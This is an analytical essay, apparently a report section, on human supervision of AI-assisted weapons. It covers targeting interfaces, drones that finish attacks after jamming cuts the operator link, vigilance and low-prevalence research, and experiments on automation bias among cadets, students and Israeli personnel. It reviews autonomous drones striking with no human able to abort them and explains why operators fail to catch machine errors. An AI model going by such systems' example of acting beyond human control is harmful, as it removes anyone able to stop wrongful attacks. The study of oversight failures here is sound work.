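Design rules for weapon interfaces cover the machine more than the target. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which Puscas quotes, required interfaces to be understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet all three requirements without showing the date of the intelligence or whether civilians are present. Puscas describes a possible exchange in which an operator enters a target's coordinates and the system returns its own coordinates with an estimate of collateral damage. The operator could then compare this information with the plan.

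The New York Times reported from a test of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that lets a drone finish an attack by itself. The pilot placed a white square over a car on the screen, and a small window showed a stabilised close-up. After he selected "pixel lock", a red banner displayed the word "ENGAGE" and cross-hairs settled on the car. Footage of the American-made Hornet drone shows a red square around a Russian truck before the drone dives, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

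These markings show the operator where the weapon is going, but not what else the object might be or how the software would respond if somebody walked in front of it. During the Underdog test, the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the screen briefly showed the option to lock on to it. The pilot laughed and steered away. He knew who was in the van, but the lock did not depend on that knowledge.

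Showing everything on the screen would give operators too much data, but simplifying the display also has drawbacks. Puscas reports that many specialists in the design of complex systems think a good interface merely hides complexity from the user rather than reducing it to a manageable level. On the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a poor display gave the crew the impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

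Design advice for ordinary software can be harmful in military systems. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) includes a recommendation to generally avoid showing low-confidence results, provided that confidence tracks the quality of the results. This makes sense for an app that sorts photographs, but on a targeting screen it could hide a shape beside the target that has a 30% chance of being a child. A low-confidence detection of a civilian may deserve more prominence than a high-confidence detection of a truck.

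The evidence on showing operators a system's uncertainty is mixed. Puscas cites studies in which this information improved performance, including when people had to take over from the machine. Yet she doubts the value of telling an operator that a target is 87% likely to be legitimate. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% consists of, and whether the screen should present the figure as 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* similarly warns that displaying a confidence value does not necessarily help people understand a result.

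These findings are compatible if the operator can act on the uncertainty. An operator who reads "Possible ambulance, roof not visible" knows to check the roof, if the camera can move, while "Truck, 87%" gives little guidance. Puscas notes that operators in studies of reconnaissance drones preferred positioning the camera to controlling the aircraft. They wanted to look for information, which they cannot do with a single fixed view.

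### Attacks that continue after the video link is lost

Even a well-designed screen cannot help an operator who has lost the signal from a drone. Jamming in the war in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have developed drones that can complete an attack without it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described drones that store an image of a target, lock onto it and keep following it if the link fails. In June 2025 the institute judged that these drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

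The Borysivka strike worked much like this. After jamming stopped two drones, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone with AI guidance. Bober compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa then released the drone from his control. It lost its connection during the descent but continued and exploded against the wall.

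The two men had checked the target before release, and nothing in the report suggests that the attack was wrongful. But after the link failed, they could not have repeated the check using the Bumblebee's camera. If civilians had come out of the building, the second drone's camera might have shown them, but Lipa could no longer have called off the attack.

When the link is lost, operators stop receiving the scene and system cues that only the weapon could send. Record and pattern cues are still available on the ground, but nobody can use them to stop that attack. If an analyst found the building on a no-strike list a second after the connection failed, it would be too late to stop the strike unless the drone could receive an order another way. A weak-signal warning is itself a system cue, but it gives no information about the target. Intercepted video described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s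 terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows several such warnings early in a flight. They may lead a pilot to lock on sooner, when the target is farther away and harder to examine.

NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, but by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. The company had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. In the test that The New York Times watched, the pilot repeatedly took back control just before the drone reached the car. The link was working, the car was alone and it was daylight. The module's main purpose is to complete attacks when jamming has cut the pilot off, so the test demonstrated an override in the conditions where the module is least needed.

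A better link can preserve some of these cues. An officer in Ukraine's Azov corps told The War Zone that the unit had fitted Starlink satellite links to some drones, which can now attack up to 250 kilometres away. He said the drones' software could recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that the corps' policy was for a person to decide. That person's view of the target depends on the satellite link.

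Other drones seem to have no operator link at all. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that captured Russian V2U drones lacked the components needed for remote control but had enough computing power to run AI software. From this and their behaviour in combat, it concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system and has continued to develop it despite civilian casualties. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones in a test cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim.

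The most detailed case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, it was to choose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way and exploded.

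Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones used in these attacks, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was watching, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The software is stronger evidence that the drones selected targets independently. Ukrainian officials say they examined it and found it was trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. Reporters photographed computer modules from two other drones, and Nvidia, which made the modules, confirmed what they were, but the account of the software comes only from officials on one side of the war.

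If that account is right, the drone's camera may have recorded people near the petrol station, but no one could see the picture. Humans decided to send the drone there, and local air-defence officials say Russia was deliberately aiming such drones at civilian objects. Its operators might not have wanted to stop the attack even with a perfect view, but without a link, no commander could have stopped it.

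## Why operators miss errors while monitoring a reliable machine

An operator with a working link and a clear display can still fail to notice a cue on the screen. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators became less accurate the longer they kept watch, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) recounts. Most later research tested students at computers or people who screen luggage and medical images. Their task resembles a weapon supervisor's in that the item that matters seldom appears.

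### Attention during a long watch

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that participants in Mackworth's first major laboratory study, published in 1948, detected clearly fewer brief targets after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so ordering operators to stay alert is probably a weak safeguard.

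The decline can also set in sooner. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets fell sharply during a monotonous 18-minute task. It fell less than half as much if they received periodic feedback.

Researchers still disagree about what declines when operators monitor a reliable machine. They use signal detection theory to calculate an observer's sensitivity and response bias from two rates. When an operator supervises a weapon, the hit rate is the share of wrongful decisions the operator stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions the operator stops. Researchers usually express response bias as a decision threshold, the amount of evidence of an error the operator needs before intervening. A higher threshold lowers both rates, while a loss of sensitivity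 brings them closer together.

A falling hit rate could mean either a higher threshold for reporting a signal or lower sensitivity, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to measuring vigilance by detections alone. In separate experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose during a watch, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The dispute has lasted so long partly because people in these experiments raise few false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is already close to zero, it has no room to fall, so a higher threshold looks like lower sensitivity.

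A third possibility is that observers look away or daydream, and for a while respond to nothing. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline. In recent experiments they describe, people who were more motivated or interested daydreamed less and kept up their performance better. Exhaustion alone can't easily explain this.

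The cause of a missed error matters to a commander. Clearer orders about when to intervene could help an operator with a high threshold, who may have seen the odd track but not thought it odd enough to act on. They won't help an operator who was thinking about something else and never saw the track.

### Rare errors

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they have not been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

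Later work has largely confirmed the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliably smaller shift than novices, so experience alone is unlikely to protect a weapon crew. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

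Few of these experiments used targets as rare as a reliable machine's errors. In one that did, players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a targeting system errs in many different ways, each kind of error may be very rare even when errors as a whole are not.

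Some of these misses come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that observers who nearly always answer "absent" can start giving that answer too quickly. An operator who has approved 200 targets in a row could likewise start approving them too quickly.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right, presumably because the feedback confirmed how rare the targets were. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays contained a target. When targets were rarer, people who received feedback missed a larger share of them, while people who received none raised more false alarms, with no reliable change in their miss rate. The effect may therefore be weaker for an operator who approves strikes and never learns the results than for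 a crew that repeatedly sees that the machine was right. However, even Cox's rarer targets were far more common than errors in a weapon that a force would be willing to use.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) call the effect stubborn, although they reduced it by inserting known targets that closely resembled the real ones.

### Why most overrides are mistakes

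An operator might drift towards accepting everything because most of their objections would be mistaken. In a hypothetical case, a machine makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and the operator flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. The operator would then flag 7 wrong decisions and about 50 correct ones.

The operator stops 7 of the 10 wrong decisions and lets 3 through. The operator also blocks 5% of the 990 sound decisions, or about 50. Of the roughly 57 overrides, only 7 are right, or about one in eight. As with the two crews earlier, most overrides are mistakes because sound decisions far outnumber wrong ones, here by 99 to 1.

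The next table shows the effect of changing the threshold while the operator's sensitivity stays the same. It uses the standard form of the theory, which assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both sound and wrong decisions, with equal spread.

| Operator's threshold | Wrong decisions stopped | Wrong decisions let through | Sound decisions blocked | Overrides that are right | Total mistakes |
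|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 185 | 1 in 22 | 186 |
| As in the example | 7 | 3 | 50 | 1 in 8 | 53 |
| High | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 in 10 | 16 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | No overrides | 10 |

The operator who approves everything makes the fewest mistakes of the four and is right 99% of the time. Some thresholds result in slightly fewer mistakes, but even the one that minimises total mistakes would let through eight or nine of the machine's ten wrong decisions. A force that grades its operators on the percentage of correct decisions therefore rewards them for approving almost everything.

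The grading changes if some mistakes count for more than others. A commander might consider letting a wrongful attack through to be 20 times as bad as blocking a sound one. On the table's rounded figures, the example operator is then the best of the four, with a weighted cost of 110, compared with 130 for the high threshold and 200 for approving everything. In general, an operator should intervene when

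(probability of this evidence if the decision is wrong) ÷ (probability of this evidence if it is sound) > (sound decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (cost of blocking a sound decision ÷ cost of letting a wrong one through)

If missing a wrong decision is as bad as overriding a sound one, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely under a wrong decision as under a sound one to justify an override. If missing a wrong decision is 20 times as bad, about five times as likely is enough. A force that wants its operators to intervene on modest evidence therefore has to tell them that it accepts many mistaken overrides.

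Operators may well learn from experience to leave the machine alone. A mistaken override is visible at once, because it delays a strike or lets a real missile come closer, and somebody will probably ask the operator to explain it. The three wrongful attacks in the example may never come to light if nobody investigates them. The operator would then know that seven out of eight overrides were mistaken, but would not know about the errors that might justify overriding more often.

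Klein and Feltmate describe a similar process within a single watch. Observers often expect too many targets at first, and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this as a major cause of the rising threshold for reporting a target.

### Checking less often

An operator usually has other work to do, such as talking on the radio, following friendly aircraft or preparing the next mission. Checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error, so operators look at it less. This is sensible up to a point, but it makes them more likely to miss brief signs of an error. If a sign lasts 10 seconds, an operator who looks at the display every 20 seconds has a one in two chance of seeing it, while one who looks once a minute has a one in six chance.

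*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that working with automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Forty people used a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

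After about 20 minutes, participants detected substantially fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. In a second experiment, in which monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Competing tasks were therefore an important part of the problem. A force could have one crew member do nothing but monitor, although Mackworth's results suggest that this person would need relief before long.

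In two cases from outside the laboratory, drivers had a full view of the road but were occupied with something else. Kahn and colleagues recount how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver using Autopilot died when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

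### The same task with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without automation, which the 1993 experiment had not done. It tested 80 students in a simulated flight task. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

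The aid stayed silent during six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. On six other occasions, the aid gave false instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. The students made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%).

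The students missed events that the aid failed to report even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results. According to Skitka's fuller account in *Automation*, a report for NASA, the aid notified students of 94% of events, but they estimated the figure at only 81%. The students who missed the most events tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

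Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second member of each pair, the co-pilot, had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch displays, so the result applies best to crews in which everyone is busy.

Professional pilots can make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had five other indicators to check for a fire, and the experimenters had reminded them of this beforehand. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

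Skitka's NASA report shows that students with the aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The summary of the 1999 paper states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 failures. Scoring was not quite uniform, because any button press counted as noticing a silent event, whereas an ordinary event required the right button.

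The students would therefore have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of the 12 failures did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on an ordinary event.

The same figures also cast doubt on how much the students added. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but went wrong on about five of the events it handled properly, so together they did hardly better than the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey (2020) note that people working with decision aids often do worse than the automation would alone. This is a reason not to assume that adding a human check always improves accuracy, though in a weapon a few well-chosen overrides might matter more than the overall score.

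### Losing the picture of the situation

People who control something by hand have to keep track of it. Once a machine takes over, they can lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes the results as the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Supervisors get worse at predicting what the system will do and at processing new information. When the system fails, they may struggle to find the cause or choose the right response.

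An operator who has not been watching a machine closely may miss its errors, and also needs longer to judge whether it is wrong. An air-defence operator who has followed an aircraft for ten minutes may remember that it took off from a civilian airport and has kept a steady course. One who looks up only when the machine marks the aircraft as hostile sees a symbol, a speed and a height, and has to reconstruct its history before judging whether the label is wrong. That takes up part of the time available to override the machine.

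*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It suggests that a system that only points out aircraft leaves its operator better prepared to step in than one that also classifies them, chooses a response and fires.

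### When a better machine still does less harm

These findings suggest that operators may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable, because there are fewer errors to find and less reason to look. The strongest evidence for this comes from research on rare targets. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability, and the lumberjack effect concerns how much of a task the machine performs, so neither directly shows that operators monitor less well with each gain in accuracy.

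A worse monitor does not by itself mean more wrongful attacks. The number that go ahead is

number of decisions × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the operator misses

Halving the machine's error rate therefore reduces the harm unless the operator's miss rate doubles. The figures below are illustrative and start from the earlier example.

| Situation | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Share missed | Wrongful attacks that go ahead |
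|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Half the error rate, somewhat worse monitor | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Half the error rate, much worse monitor | 1,000 | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| One-fifth of the error rate, monitor catches nothing | 1,000 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Half the error rate, somewhat worse monitor, three times the use | 3,000 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |

The fourth row shows that a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs losing the human check entirely. The operator misses 3 errors in every 1,000 decisions the original machine makes, so any machine that makes fewer than 3 errors per 1,000 decisions does less harm even if nobody is watching it.

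Experiments mostly suggest that as targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In the 2005 baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per 1,000 bags fell by a factor of about 12. In the baggage-screening game, however, the total could rise. An item that appears in 1% of cases and has an 8% miss rate is missed 0.8 times per 1,000 cases, while one that appears in 0.15% of cases and has a 73% miss rate is missed 1.1 times. The published rates are averages over groups of items, so this comparison shows only that an increase is possible.

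Reliability also helps in ordinary use. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people with highly reliable aids are faster and more accurate than people with unreliable ones, and that an aid below about 70 to 75% reliability may be worse than none. Making a weapon less accurate to keep its operator alert would therefore usually do more harm than good.

The bottom row of the table shows the more realistic worry. A force that trusts its new machine may use it for many more attacks, so total harm can rise even though each attack is less likely to be wrongful. The remaining errors may also be the plausible ones that are hardest to recognise, or the ones that kill the most people, and a simple count of errors would not show either.

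The machine's accuracy may also drop in conditions its designers did not test. Suppose the machine in the third row normally makes 5 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its operator has come to miss 70% of them. If unfamiliar terrain or a new kind of decoy raises the error rate to 50 in 1,000, 35 wrongful attacks go ahead for every 1,000 decisions until the operator starts looking more closely. An operator who still missed only 30% would have let 15 through.

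## When people accept or reject a machine's target identification

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether the machine is wrong. In Skitka's simulated flights, students followed most of their aid's false instructions even though reliable gauges contradicted them. Later experiments were closer to military use. Participants identified aircraft or decided whether to approve drone strikes, and in some experiments they were soldiers or officer cadets. The results seem to conflict, since people in one experiment deferred to the machine in about two-thirds of disagreements, while in another the machine's labels had no measurable effect.

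### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

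Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time. They sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still undergoing testing.

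The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features against a guide. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds counted, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

These figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they also count rounds with right advice, which could not mislead anyone. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, the rates roughly doubled, to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so cadets still followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians. The higher rates come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

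Even the higher rates include participants whose first answer was already wrong, so the wrong advice gave them nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If cadets were as accurate in the easier test rounds, they changed a right answer about 10% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. The rate for civilians would be 18% if all their first answers were right, and about 35% if they did no better than in the practice rounds.

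The experiment's other main result has a more serious version of this problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the rounds counted and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the participant did not change their answer. But the 516 rounds counted for cadets are close to the 524 easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice of any kind, correct or not. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

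At 77% accuracy, about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" would be cases where the cadet agreed with the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. But a person who agrees with the machine has not rejected it, so the nearly equal rejection rates do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI.

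The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. Willingness to believe an AI could easily have changed in those three years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but that is true only of the identification itself. The cadets also attended one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries.

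Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The description made little difference to civilians in the comparison group. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the information is true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A military that exaggerated how well it had tested a system could therefore mislead its operators, especially the more careful ones.

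The experiment measured only commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's incorrect advice. Cadets had to identify every aircraft, and in rounds without advice they could not revise their answers. The experiment therefore did not test whether they would notice a threat that a machine had failed to report, or halt an engagement that had already begun.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

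The civilians came from a larger survey experiment that used the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted.

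The results followed that curve. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25% at intermediate scores, then fell to 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject.

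However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers after any AI advice, right or wrong. A person who switches less often may be better at spotting bad advice or may simply be more stubborn. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the high-knowledge end of the curve is weak evidence about engineers or trained operators.

Another result does suggest that people who know more about AI judge its advice better. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and then changed their answers after AI advice. Among those who knew least about AI, only about half of the changes corrected a mistake, and the rest spoiled a right answer. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% were corrections. If the pattern holds for operators, knowledge of AI may help them choose when to accept a machine's identification, which is more useful than accepting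 it less often.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with about 18% for those with perfect scores. Changing their answers is reasonable for people who cannot tell the aircraft apart, since they have little reason to prefer their own guess. But it also means that operators who are poor at a task are badly placed to supervise a machine that does it.

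### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They had 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online control a simulated armed drone. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to take the task seriously.

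In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph carried either a tick, meaning enemies, or a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

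The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes, and its assessments were random. Almost everyone kept their answer when it agreed. When it disagreed, students still changed their identification 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3%. Students also reversed their decision on whether to fire in 61.9% of these cases, and online participants in 66.7%.

Students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Among online participants it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), gives rounded figures of 70% and 50%. The lower figures apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed, so accuracy over all 12 trials must have fallen less.

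This was automation bias, but the participants could hardly have discovered how bad the robot was, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Their only clue was that its answers differed from theirs half the time, or in six of 12 trials. If the robot had been right 90% of the time and a student 72% of the time, with independent errors, their answers would still have differed in about 32% of trials (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90), or roughly four in 12. Seeing six differences instead of four was weak evidence that the robot was useless.

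If the robot had been that good, it would also have been right in about 78% of the disagreements, so giving way would have been sensible. Online participants did rate the robot's ability at this task above their own, at 3.8 out of 5 on average compared with 2.9. So their mistake was largely to assume, without evidence, that a machine that claimed to process images was good at it. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often.

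But participants didn't follow the robot blindly. Those who changed their identification had an average initial confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to cause harm than by bad advice to hold back. If so, wrongful attacks would be somewhat less likely than how often people gave way overall implies.

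The robot's appearance made little difference. Some students faced a life-size robot that turned its head and gestured, while others saw it projected on a screen, and both groups changed their identifications about equally often when the robot disagreed. Online participants changed theirs in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a camera-equipped machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. A plain targeting screen could therefore be nearly as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

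Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. None of the photographs showed any sign of who was in the building. The experiment shows how people respond when a machine contradicts them and their own evidence is only a faint memory.

### Labels in a shooting task

Officer cadets in Australia did not show the same deference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test of 81 cadets. Each cadet played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a person appeared and eventually produced a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The cadet could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

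About a third of the clips carried correct labels like those that image-recognition software produces, another third carried wrong ones, and the rest had none. First, 54 cadets watched clear footage. When the labels had no effect, the researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy, so they showed darker, blurred footage to another 27 cadets.

| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
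|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with blurred footage the cadets did best with wrong labels. But the experiment was small, with about 216 decisions for each type of label on clear footage and 108 on blurred footage. Chance alone could easily produce differences of up to about 8 percentage points with clear footage and 12 with blurred footage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets reported that the labels influenced them more when the footage was blurred, and in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels on such footage they said the label had affected their decision negatively.

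Cadets made their worst mistakes when the person held an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimate from their model that, with clear footage, a wrong label and a person in military clothing, cadets made the right decision 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person held the camera, meaning that most would have shot the person with the camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%.

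Correct labels could have been most useful here. However, the model estimated one average effect of labels for both objects, so it does not show whether correct labels prevented some of these shootings. Cadets also remained very confident when they were wrong, so a commander could not have used their confidence to decide which shots to question.

Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed the first mistake. Distrust was the right response in this experiment, though Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present it as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. Half the labels were wrong, which made them useless for telling a weapon from a harmless object. The same reaction would be a mistake with a system that was right 95% of the time, since the cadets would be ignoring 19 correct labels for every wrong one.

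### Israeli personnel and AI recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies of military personnel, also found reluctance to rely on AI. The paper, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

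*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when they believed the information came from human intelligence officers than when they believed it came from an AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, warns against drawing too much from one study, but objects that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

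The objection is fair, and the result matters because the participants and the interface were much closer to real targeting than those in the other experiments. But preferring human advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as reliable as the human source. Someone with good reason to think the machine is less reliable should approve fewer of its recommendations.

People can prefer human advice and still rely too much on a machine. Suppose a force reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are sound and 50 are wrong. If reviewers believe human analysts made them, they approve 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the wrong ones. If they believe an AI made them, they approve 85% of the sound ones and still approve 60% of the wrong ones.

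| Supposed source | Sound recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 48 | 35 |
| AI | 143 | 30 |

These hypothetical reviewers are more reluctant to follow the AI, rejecting about three times as many of its sound recommendations, but they still approve 30 of its 50 errors. A researcher who compared only overall approval rates would notice their reluctance but not the wrongful strikes they approved.

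The researchers conclude that the extra detail in explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but it could also have closed the gap by making people more willing to approve anything the AI proposed. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to include recommendations known to be wrong and see whether explanations help people reject those in particular.

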